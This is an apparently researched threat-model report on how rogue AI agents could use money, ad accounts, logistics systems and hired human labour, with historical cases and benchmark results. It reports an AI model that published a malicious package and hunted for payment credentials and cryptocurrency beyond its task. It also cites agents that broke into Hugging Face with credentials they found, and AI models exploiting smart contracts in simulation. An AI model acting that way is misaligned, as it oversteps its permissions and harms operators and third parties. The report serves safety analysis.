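An agent that shops for a person can pay with a card token instead of the card number. The bank can restrict or cancel the token without replacing the card. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens for whichever card the customer has chosen. The bank can still refuse a purchase, and the customer can dispute one that goes through.

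Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a mandate, which the user signs with a cryptographic key. The mandate states what the agent may buy, such as running shoes for under $120, so the shop and the payment company can check the purchase against it. They couldn't do this with a credential alone. The mandate helps less if its wording is vague, or if the agent buys a permitted item for a purpose the user never approved.

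A spending limit works only if the payment system enforces it. Knight Capital's $2 million limit had no effect because its systems didn't enforce it. A system that limits each payment also needs to limit the total, because an agent can make thousands of small payments in an hour.

Card fees make very small payments uneconomic, so agents that buy data or computing in tiny amounts increasingly use stablecoins. The best-known scheme is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched in May 2025. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) explains how it works. An agent requests an item from a server, which replies with a price, an address to pay and the tokens it accepts. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its key, signs the payment, and the server delivers the item. The agent needs no account with the seller, and no person has to approve the purchase.

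A wallet can require human approval for payments, which x402 does not. Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, requires users to confirm every transaction in a separate window when an agent uses its tools for certain financial applications, according to crypto.news. An operator who wants an agent to make hundreds of tiny purchases has a reason to avoid this requirement, since someone would have to confirm each one.

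The card companies now support x402 as well as their own schemes. In July, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that oversees shared software projects, launched an organisation to run x402. The organisation's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express. x402 is meant to cover cards as well as stablecoins. Google has also built x402 into AP2, according to Stellar, a foundation that supports a blockchain of the same name.

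It is still unclear who pays when an agent gets a purchase wrong. Visa notes that the user, the company running the agent, the model's developer and the merchant could each be responsible, and that existing law was not written for this. Chargeback rules also depend on there being one clear order to dispute. There is no settled way to reverse a mistaken payment when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

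### How much agents spend

Agents account for a tiny share of card payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agent payments remained "very small in the big scheme" of Visa's business (Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026)). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. In July, Mastercard cited research estimating that agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases worldwide, and 0.2% by value. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, expects people to let agents pay only as they gain confidence in them through use (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026)).

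Payments through x402 are easier to count because blockchains are public, but harder to interpret. FintecDaily, citing the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, reports that x402 had handled more than 165 million transactions by September 2026, worth over $50 million in total. Of the 138 million transactions on the Base blockchain, 87% were for ten cents or less.

Many of these transactions were not real purchases. After Visa and the data company Artemis removed the test payments and sham trades they could identify, 109.6 million transactions remained up to 21 April 2026, worth $15.0 million in total, or about 14 cents each. Forkast, which is more sceptical about x402, cites an Artemis finding that over 95% of activity was machines testing the system, and a March estimate of about $28,000 a day in real commerce. A rival scheme from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo had handled only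 about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

The two counts of genuine transactions differ widely, though both rely on Artemis. The dollar amounts are closer, since Visa's total works out to roughly $43,000 a day. On either estimate, all the agents using x402 together spend less in a day than many supermarkets take in.

Taking over a typical agent wallet would probably give a rogue agent little leverage. Base attributes about 165 million transactions to more than 480,000 agents. If those transactions account for the $50 million, the average agent has spent about $100 since the scheme began. But some wallets could hold far more than their agents have spent, and public totals don't show what limits their owners have set.

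### Mythos 5's attempt to pay for a phone number

Claude Mythos 5 tried to spend money during the test in which it published a malicious package on PyPI. It needed an e-mail address to open an account there, and a phone number to get the e-mail address. When it couldn't find a free number, it tried to buy one. Anthropic reports that the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, and the model eventually found a free e-mail provider.

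The failure is weak evidence that payment checks stop rogue agents, because Anthropic doesn't say why each attempt failed. At one checkout page, the model entered a test card number, which developers use to test payment forms without moving money. A payment company can refuse a test card without sophisticated fraud detection. An agent with a funded wallet and permission to use it would have found it much easier to pay.

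It's also unclear whether the model meant to spend anyone's real money. It described the checkout as simulated and assumed that the exercise would provide cryptocurrency for its players, though its statements about what was real were unreliable. Anthropic notes that a hacking exercise is unlikely to involve searching for cryptocurrency, so having to search for it should have made the model doubt its assumption.

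The attempt does show that an agent may look for money even when its task has nothing to do with money. Mythos 5 was trying to get a phone number, and only so that it could get an e-mail address. Lack of money slowed the model down but didn't stop it. The search for a number, including the brief search for funds, took about 260 of the run's 1,881 actions.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks send one another payment orders through SWIFT, a messaging network that more than 11,000 institutions use. SWIFT carries only the order, and the money moves when the receiving bank acts on it. In 2016, Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank.

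The Reuters journalists Das and Spicer reconstructed how thieves tried to empty Bangladesh Bank's account at the New York Fed. The thieves had obtained the credentials of a SWIFT operator at Bangladesh Bank. On 4 February 2016, they sent the New York Fed 35 orders totalling $951 million in about four hours. The New York Fed said the orders were "fully authenticated" by SWIFT, according to Fortune's *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer over this theft and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, but the charges remain allegations.

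The sum was small for the New York Fed, which handled about $800 billion of payments a day, but the orders were very unusual for this customer. Bangladesh Bank had sent only 285 orders in the previous eight months, none of them paying an individual, but most of the new orders did. Card companies can spot such changes as they happen, but the New York Fed usually looked for unusual payments a day later.

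The New York Fed initially rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of correspondent banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again that day. Five orders, worth $101 million, went through automatically. The Fed stopped the other 30, worth $850 million.

Accounts differ on why the New York Fed stopped the 30 orders. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports the Fed's explanation that it held them for a sanctions review and only later considered them potentially fraudulent. Das and Spicer trace the closer scrutiny to the word "Jupiter", which appeared in the address of a Philippine bank due to receive the money and was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions. A person familiar with the case called this a "total fluke". According to an internal Bangladesh Bank document described in Gulf Times'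 *Fed had major lapse in robbery*, however, the orders lacked details about the recipients.

The word "Jupiter" can't fully explain why the Fed blocked some orders and paid others, because four of the five paid orders also contained it. Timing may explain some of the difference, since staff began flagging orders for review only after those payments had gone out. A source close to Bangladesh Bank also told Reuters that names on the paid orders appeared on some of the blocked ones, which should have raised suspicion.

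One of the five payments, $20 million for a foundation in Sri Lanka, came back because the thieves had misspelled "foundation". The other four, totalling $81 million, went to accounts in the Philippines.

### Why a valid order could still fail

SWIFT showed that the orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system, but the New York Fed did not have to pay them immediately. The Fed had its own reasons to examine a payment, and any money it sent then passed through other banks. As a result, more than 90% of the requested sum either never left the account or was returned. An AI agent with the same credential would have faced the same checks, because none of them depended on who sent the orders.

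Most of these checks were not designed to catch theft, though. The sanctions review was meant to find forbidden recipients, and the format check was meant to find incomplete orders. Misspelling "foundation" saved $20 million, but a current language model would be unlikely to make that mistake. A comparison with Bangladesh Bank's normal payments would have given a much better reason to stop the orders, and it could have worked before any money left.

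People were too slow to save the remaining $81 million. At the end of Thursday in New York, Fed staff asked Bangladesh Bank about 12 of the orders. It was almost 4 a.m. in Dhaka, at the start of the weekend, and the thieves had sabotaged the system that printed SWIFT messages. Bangladesh Bank discovered the theft on Saturday and e-mailed the New York Fed asking it to stop all payments, but the Fed monitored that address only on weekdays. Nobody at the Fed answered the bank's calls or fax either. On Monday evening in New York, four days after the first order, the Fed confirmed that it had alerted the other banks. By then, the money had disappeared into the Philippine casino industry.

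Human review helps only if the people involved can reach each other before the payment becomes final. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders. Services Australia had a similar problem ten years later with OpenAI's e-mail about the Medicare portal.

Recovering the money has been slow. Philippine authorities returned $15 million, but about $66.4 million is still missing, according to Dhaka's Daily Observer. In September 2025, a Dhaka court ordered $81 million confiscated from the Philippine bank that received the transfers (BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025)). Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit in New York was still running in March 2026 (ruling in New York State Courts' *Bangladesh Bank vs. Rizal Commercial Banking* (2026)).

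### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

Smart contracts have no equivalent of the New York Fed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code, for example to run a loan or a currency exchange, without an employee approving the payments. If the code has a flaw, the program may pay a thief. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application.

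In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could take from smart contracts, using simulated copies of blockchains so that no real money moved. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Because models might have read about the older attacks in training, the main result covers only contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, or 56%, and took $4.6 million in simulated funds. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum.

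Every contract in this test had a flaw that somebody had already exploited, so the $4.6 million doesn't show what an agent would earn by searching for new flaws. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of about $218. The researchers expected the cost to fall sharply.

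A later version of the test suggests that agents have become much more capable. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded against all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next-best model. That is almost eight times the 2025 total, but the two totals aren't directly comparable because the contracts were different and some held far more money. The comparison between models is more reliable because they attacked the same contracts.

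The update gives no new estimate of the profit from searching contracts without known flaws. That estimate would be more useful for judging whether an agent could support itself this way. Both studies value the tokens at the exchange rate on the day of the original attack. They don't test whether an agent could spend the proceeds, or whether anyone would freeze them first.

### Money as harm and as a means

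An unauthorised payment can do serious harm by itself. Such payments took public money from Bangladesh and private money from Balancer's users. But the largest loss among these cases, Knight Capital's $460 million, came from software that was already allowed to trade for the firm, not from theft. For direct harm, the size of the accounts an agent can use matters more than whether it has its own wallet.

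Much smaller sums matter if an agent uses the money to get something else. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only $168 of computing to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. FintecDaily reports that access to AI models is the largest category of purchases through x402 on Base, followed by data and search services. An agent with a modest stablecoin balance can therefore already buy some of the resources it would need to keep working, without opening an account with each seller.

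So far, lack of money has rarely held rogue agents back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers and used credentials they had found, and Mythos 5 managed with a free e-mail address. ROME mined cryptocurrency, but its developers didn't report that it bought anything. Money would matter more to an agent that had to pay for its own computers, which none of these agents did. Some published threat models estimate that rogue agents could earn very large sums, but the profit in the 2025 simulation was only $218.

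Small purchases may also be harder to notice than a large theft. The thieves who targeted Bangladesh Bank requested transfers of nearly a billion dollars in one day, and the New York Fed still didn't begin a full review until the next day. An agent that misspends its operator's money on a few hours of computing leaves a record, but the purchase may look like any other business expense.

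## Advertising platforms and how far bought attention moves people

An agent with money can buy attention as well as computing. Advertising platforms sell attention through software to almost anyone with an account and a means of payment, and by late 2026 several of them let AI agents place orders. Reaching a large audience costs little, but a campaign that showed each voter hundreds of ads barely changed their turnout. There appears to be no public case of an AI agent taking over an ad account on its own initiative, so the evidence on misuse comes from cases involving human fraudsters and propagandists.

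### How automated ad buying works

The documentation of X, the social network, describes the usual structure of an advertising account. The account draws on a funding source, such as a card. In it, the advertiser creates a campaign with a budget of, say, $10 a day. The campaign contains one or more "line items", each with a goal (such as visits to a website), a bid and a description of who should see the ad.

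The platform then reviews the ad, mostly with software. In November 2025, a Reuters reporter tested the review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Meta began approving one set of ads within 20 minutes, according to the articles collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Approved ads compete in auctions. When someone opens the app, the platform compares the bids of advertisers who want to reach that kind of person, usually along with an estimate of how likely the person is to respond, and shows the winner's ad. This takes a fraction of a second, so nobody approves each showing. The platform also uses people's responses to choose which ads to show them later. According to Meta's own documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

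Pausing a campaign stops further spending almost at once, but it doesn't recover the money already spent or make people forget the ads they saw.

### What platforms let AI agents do

Meta first let outside AI systems manage advertisers' accounts on 29 April 2026, starting with Claude and ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens ads MCP to any app cutting integration code to zero*. In July it extended this access to any developer's agent. Levitan and Patel (2026), in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers*, explain that agents can create, edit and delete campaigns, and that rules on an account can restrict an agent to reading data or make its changes wait for approval. Companies that manage many accounts can also set these rules through software and loosen them as they come to trust the agent. The approval rule therefore guarantees human review only while a person controls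 the rule. An agent can also read the account's log of changes (Meta, *Ads MCP Server*), and an operator could use the same log to check what the agent had done.

Other platforms differ in how much they let agents do. Despins (2026), in *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*, says agents can create and delete campaigns and read billing data, though Amazon limits this to partners that already have credentials for its advertising interface. TikTok offers agents about 400 tools, requires no developer credential, and promotes the service as running whole campaigns "without human intervention at every step". X creates every new campaign paused, so it can't spend anything until it is activated. However, X also gives the agent a tool to activate campaigns, so the pause doesn't guarantee that a person will review the campaign first.

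Google and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, currently let agents only read data through their official connections. Google also offers a tool that writes code for changing campaigns through its ordinary interface, so an agent may still be able to make changes that way. Snap requires an administrator to approve each agent that an organisation connects to its *Ads MCP*, and warns about prompt injection. It plans to let agents make changes in a future release.

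An agent's leverage depends heavily on whose account it controls. Internal Meta documents from July 2024 show that the Chinese retailers Shein and Temu together spent an average of $17 million a day on Facebook and Instagram, while a local shop might spend $10 a day. The most obvious harm to the account's owner is wasted money, which a budget cap enforced by the platform would limit.

The known break-ins by agents, such as those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, didn't involve ad accounts. But a rogue agent in an ad account could be hard to recognise, because overspending or a changed message might look like ordinary bad marketing.

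### How well review keeps out bad advertisers

Many fraudsters get through Meta's ad review. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta estimated in one internal document that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads with clear signs of fraud every day.

Meta's software had flagged many of these advertisers, but the company banned them only if the software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Below that threshold, Meta charged likely scammers more to win an auction, to try to deter them. Some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Part of the problem was therefore how Meta chose to respond to warnings, as it was with OpenAI's early alerts about its agents.

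Human review sometimes kept scam ads running longer. When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's large Chinese partner agencies, the ad stayed up until a person had checked it, which could take days or never happen. This protected advertisers from mistaken removals, but according to an internal Meta document, the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

Meta replied that the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but it didn't provide a corrected figure. It said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that charging suspected scam advertisers more had reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its revenue. The fall in reports is some evidence of improvement, but people can report only the scams they notice. Meta estimated in 2023 that it had ignored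 or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, which may have discouraged people from filing them.

Checking advertisers' identities seems to reduce scam ads. In Meta's tests, mandatory verification immediately cut them by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it had also introduced several other measures, including its own AI system for scanning ads. Some of Taiwan's improvement made the problem worse in other countries, because Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often there. Verification would hinder a rogue agent trying to open its own account, but not one working in its operator's verified account.

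Rhode Island has sued Meta, accusing it of profiting from scam ads and helping to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts set up to post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind the ads it shows, for instance through verification. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

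Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it removed 159 million scam ads in the past year, according to Associated Press' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The figure of 15 billion a day counts every time a scam ad appeared on someone's screen, and a single ad can appear millions of times before Meta removes it, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

### The Internet Research Agency's ads

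An ad can reach people without changing what they think or do. A platform can count how many people saw an ad, but measuring its effect requires comparing them with similar people who didn't.

The only figures for the best-known foreign propaganda campaign on Facebook measure its reach. In September 2017, Facebook said that accounts probably based in Russia had spent about $100,000 on ads between June 2015 and May 2017 (Abramson, 2017). The accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda online, and bought about 3,000 ads at an average of $33 each. According to PBS, most of the ads didn't mention the 2016 US presidential election but focused on divisive subjects such as immigration and gun rights.

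BloombergQuint's *Facebook Found Election Ad Spending Likely Linked to Russia* noted that even this small sum could reach millions of people. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian government-connected Internet Research Agency runs extensive social media influence campaign* gives a much larger figure, "as many as 126 million Americans", but it covers the accounts' free posts as well as the ads. Neither number shows whether anyone changed their vote.

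The case does show how easy it was to buy the ads. Meta has said that some of the Russian advertisers posing as American activists paid in rubles. In 2018 the company began requiring anyone placing political ads in the United States to provide an identity document and confirm a US address.

### A field experiment with two million voters

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of a far larger campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning American non-profit, spent $8.9 million on ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in the eight months before the 2020 presidential election. It ran 536 different ads, mainly on Facebook and Instagram, in five closely contested states. The ads were aimed at voters Acronym considered persuadable, most of whom followed politics little.

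Before the campaign, the researchers randomly chose some voters to see none of Acronym's ads. They later used official records to compare turnout among 287,735 of these voters with turnout among 1,711,547 whom Acronym had targeted. The random choice makes it unlikely that the two groups differed in some other way that affected turnout.

The platform showed the campaign's ads an average of 754 times to each targeted voter it could identify. The campaign changed turnout by an estimated −0.06 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.30 to +0.17, so the average effect was practically zero. Turnout rose by about 0.4 points among voters leaning towards Biden and fell by about 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump, though both estimates are imprecise. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* lists five corrections to the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.

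Earlier experiments were often criticized for showing people too few ads to have any effect, and this study showed enough to address that objection. But Acronym wanted to change whom people voted for, and the study could measure only whether they voted, so it would have missed any voters who switched candidates because of the ads. Facebook also matched only about 60% of the targeted voters to accounts, which lowers the measured average effect. Correcting for this would still leave an effect of only about a tenth of a percentage point.

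Even the more favourable result was expensive. Acronym spent about $2.70 for each eligible voter it targeted. If Biden leaners cost the same to target as everyone else, a 0.4-point rise in their turnout cost roughly $670 per additional voter. Aggarwal and colleagues use a figure of $150,000 for Russia's Facebook ads in 2016, apparently adding $50,000 of other suspected Russian spending to the Internet Research Agency's $100,000. At $670 per voter, that would have brought out just over 200 people. They consider it implausible that the ads changed turnout enough to affect the election result. Their argument doesn't cover the agency's free posts, which reached many more people.

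*Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) also found very small effects from ads that Floridians saw more than 1.1 million times in 2018. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) found no effect in three experiments, although registering is easier than voting. It also describes earlier evidence on parties' vote shares as mixed, so the evidence that effects are tiny is stronger for turnout than for choice of candidate. A tiny effect can still matter in a very close election, such as Arizona in 2020, which Biden won by about 0.3 percentage points.

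Fraud needs only a few people to respond. The investment ads in the Reuters test promised a return of 10% a week. More than 20,000 people saw them, and over three dozen sent inquiries, or about one in 500. That response rate would have achieved almost nothing for an election campaign, but it might have given a fraudster several victims. The FBI seized $214 million from the promoters of one stock scam that involved Facebook and Instagram ads. An ad account therefore gives more leverage to someone who needs to find a handful of willing people than to someone who needs to move a whole population.

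### AI-written ads and persuasion in conversation

AI makes it much cheaper to produce many versions of an ad. During the Reuters test, Meta's software offered the reporter ten variants of the ad, with AI-generated people of different ethnicities and new text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It proposed running them all and shifting the money to whichever did best. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has talked about testing 4,000 versions of an ad in this way. The reporter declined the offer, so the test doesn't show whether the variants would have worked better.

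Better writing may not change much in politics. Aggarwal and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments in which political ads had small effects regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Attention is also scarce. Only about 1% of showings of Acronym's promoted news stories led to a click, and just over half of its videos played for at least two seconds. However, people wrote the ads in those experiments, and none of the campaigns could select from thousands of versions. Selecting for clicks could plausibly help a fraudster more than a political campaign, since a click is much closer to what the fraudster wants.

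Conversation gives an AI more time and lets it answer objections. In experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with AI models. A conversation shifted opinions roughly 40% to 50% more than a short written message by the same model did. Tailoring the arguments to each person increased persuasion less than improving the models' training and instructions did. But the participants had agreed to join a study and stayed for several exchanges, which few people do with an ad. The results are evidence about chatbots that people choose to talk to and don't show that an AI could achieve the same effect by buying ads.

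Criminals already combine the two. In the stock scam, the ads led people into WhatsApp groups, where supposed investment advisers talked them into buying. Other frauds need no advertising. In 2024, someone took over the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme to her friends. A former colleague lost C$40,000 because he thought he was talking to her. By her estimate, Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline, and by then at least four other military colleagues had lost money. Someone who steals an account with a few hundred trusting friends can evidently do serious harm while reaching far fewer people than an ad campaign would.

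## Logistics systems and marketplaces for human labour

Logistics software directs ships, cranes, trucks and warehouse workers, so an intruder who controls it can stop goods from moving or send them to the wrong place. A truck driver who receives a pickup order normally carries it out, whereas most people who saw Acronym's ads ignored them. In 2017, malware cost the shipping company Maersk at least $250 million, although its staff kept most of the cargo moving by hand. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent taking over a logistics system. Since February 2026, agents have been able to hire people for physical tasks through a website, but few of the advertised jobs seem to lead to paid work.

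### How software moves goods

A shipment usually starts with an online booking. The shipping line's software reserves space on a vessel and sends the details to the ports at both ends. At each port, another program assigns the container a place to stand, a crane to lift it and a truck to collect it. Warehouse software turns an order into a list of items for a robot or a worker's handheld scanner. Many cranes and conveyor belts have industrial controllers like those in a water plant.

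Trucking companies find much of their work on load boards, websites where brokers advertise shipments that need a carrier. The broker may never meet the carrier, and judges whether it is genuine by its registration, account and contact details.

People still check goods and papers at several points. A clerk at the gate may compare a driver's identity document with the booking, warehouse staff count what goes onto the truck, and customs officers can open a container. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) estimates that one container can involve up to 30 parties and 200 messages, and describes the processes as largely manual and on paper. This gives many people a chance to notice a mistake, but most of them compare a document with a computer record, so they are less likely to notice when the record itself is wrong.

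### NotPetya at Maersk

The NotPetya malware began spreading on 27 June 2017 through tax-accounting software that many companies in Ukraine used. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, it entered Maersk through one computer in the company's Odessa office. The attackers were probably trying to damage Ukraine, and Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies they hit. Like the malicious releases on PyPI, NotPetya reached computers through a supplier their owners had chosen to trust.

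Maersk's chief operating officer, Vincent Clerc, said the malware hit the whole network within a few minutes (quoted in Fox Business' *Blinded by cyberattack shipping giant Maersk slowly restarts operations*). Maersk then caused part of the stoppage itself by shutting the network down to protect what was left and keeping its backup system off in case that became infected too.

Ships kept sailing, but Maersk accepted no new cargo for almost three days. Containers piled up in ports because staff couldn't look up where to send them. The company's Los Angeles terminal, the port's largest, stayed closed until 1 July. At its terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, which normally handled about 4,500 containers a day, trucks queued for miles. The head of a local trucking company said delays lasted days instead of the usual two to three hours (Transport Topics, *APM Terminal Cyber Attack Costs Drivers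 Time, Wages*).

Staff worked around the missing computers with phone calls, WhatsApp messages and Post-it notes. In Mobile, Alabama, crews loaded and unloaded ships without the usual computer coordination. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had no IT for ten days while it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, but that its volumes fell by only 20% (iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). Other figures support this estimate, though it sounds flattering. Paris and Walker (2017) reported in *Maersk Posts Loss After Cyberattack* that the attack reduced the shipping line's volumes by 2.5% in the third quarter, and a 20% drop for ten days would be about 2% of a quarter's volume.

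Maersk's business was back to normal after two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Maersk first put the cost at $200 million to $300 million and later narrowed this to $250 million to $300 million. Neither estimate includes the wages truck drivers lost while queuing or the losses of customers whose goods arrived late.

NotPetya made computers unusable without giving any instruction to a crane or a ship, so an agent could cause this kind of disruption without understanding shipping. The harm was limited because Maersk's staff could still do much of their work without computers. More than 90% of Maersk's orders already came through the internet, and Snabe expected that once all documents were digital and ships steered themselves, people would no longer be able to make up for an attack in this way.

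### The stoppage at Jaguar Land Rover

The British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shut down its IT systems after a cyberattack in late August 2025. It could not keep production going by hand, and its main British plants built no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), which grades the severity of cyber incidents in the UK, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The attack appears to be the most expensive the country has had.

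JLR's plants normally build nearly 5,000 cars a week, and each lost week cost its British manufacturing about £108 million. Five weeks at that rate comes to £540 million, less than a third of the total. The rest includes the cost of restarting slowly and rebuilding JLR's computers, and losses at suppliers and dealers.

JLR has nearly a thousand direct suppliers, which have thousands more suppliers of their own. After the cyber-attack on JLR, some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally guaranteed loan. In a survey of businesses in the Black Country, an industrial area near Birmingham, 35% had reduced working hours or told staff to stay at home, and 14% were making redundancies (Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack*). Most respondents were in JLR's supply chain, so the results don't describe local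 businesses in general.

Suppliers lost new orders and had to wait for money JLR already owed them. About a month after the attack, Jaguar Land Rover's *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) reported that the company had restored enough of its invoicing system to start clearing a backlog of payments. The company's parts logistics centre, which supplies dealers around the world, was only then returning to full operation.

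The £1.9 billion is an estimate from a model, not from companies' accounts. The Cyber Monitoring Centre made it in October 2025, when it had to assume that full production would resume in early January. The estimate ranges from £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and excludes losses abroad.

*A US$2.5bil whodunit* (The Star, 2026) reports that a loose group of cybercriminals first claimed responsibility for the attack on JLR, but investigators now see Russian involvement. Nothing suggests that an AI agent took part. The attackers broke into one company, and the harm spread to others through cancelled orders and late payments. CrowdStrike's faulty update, by contrast, directly disabled computers at thousands of companies at once. A threat model that counted only the computers an intruder controls would badly underestimate the leverage in a case like JLR.

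### Cargo theft through freight accounts

Cargo thieves need the logistics system to keep working. In April 2026, the FBI warned that criminals had hacked freight brokers and carriers and were posing as them on load boards, according to a summary by tedarikzinciri-news (2026), a supply-chain news site.

The best figures on cargo theft come from CargoNet, which tracks it for the data company Verisk. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) reports that losses in the United States and Canada rose 60% in 2025. The number of incidents hardly changed, at 3,594, but thieves chose more valuable loads, so the average value stolen rose from $202,364 to $273,990. In the first quarter of 2026, Verisk recorded 767 incidents, 5.3% fewer than a year earlier.

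These totals don't show how much theft began with a compromised account. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that in the third quarter of 2025, some groups were switching from account takeovers to simpler thefts of parked trailers because the industry had introduced new tools against fraud. The following spring, Verisk's *Incident volume falls as organized crime reshapes cargo theft landscape* (2026) forecast that impersonating real carriers would remain central to cargo theft. The totals are also incomplete. FleetOwner's *How cargo theft is changing in 2026* suggests that true losses are probably 10 to 15 times higher, which would mean roughly $7 billion to $11 billion, though the range is so wide that the estimate is close to a guess.

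Redirection gives much less leverage per intrusion than disruption. Maersk's loss from NotPetya equals about a thousand average cargo thefts. A false booking moves one load, which someone still has to collect by truck, whereas NotPetya stopped work at terminals on several continents at once. But redirection gives the thief something to sell, while the attackers behind NotPetya gained nothing from shutting Maersk's terminals. Redirection may also be harder to reverse than a shutdown, because a stolen load is hard to recover once it has been resold.

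Pickup is an obvious place to require human approval, because staff are already there to hand over the goods. But FleetOwner calls it the weakest link, since high turnover and limited training leave many of these staff poorly prepared. Verisk advises companies to confirm changes by calling a number they already have on file, and to have drivers check in during long stops. Both checks would work as well against an AI agent as against a person.

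### Services that let software hire people

An AI agent can pay people to do physical tasks that it can't do itself, such as collecting a parcel. RentAHuman, a website launched in early February 2026 by the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani, lets agents search for people by skill, location and price, post tasks and pay for the work. The tasks range from taking a photograph to attending a meeting. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, workers send proof, such as photos, before they are paid through a card service, in cryptocurrency or with credit on the site.

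RentAHuman attracted heavy press coverage. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the site's own count, more than 776,000 people signed up within weeks. But not everyone who signs up works there, and the article's writer joined mostly out of curiosity. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing.

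Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, because some sought hundreds of workers. The paper's figures for filled places are inconsistent, but they imply that requesters had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of the total. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. More than 90% of listings allowed remote work, so at that point the site offered agents limited physical reach.

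Requesters had posted 99 of the 303 listings through software channels instead of the website. A person can use the same channels or direct an agent step by step, so this doesn't prove that an AI decided to post them. The site's labels didn't help settle this, since they described all 99 requesters as human. Some of the 99 listings arrived in rapid bursts or reused the same text, which at least suggests automation.

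A later study, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), found more physical work but not much more evidence of agents. It covered 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Excluding advertisements and other posts that asked for no work left 779, of which 48.5% required physical action. The site labelled the requester as an agent or bot in only 71 of the 779, and those 71 came from just 19 account names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 tasks. Two rival marketplaces were almost empty and remained so in August.

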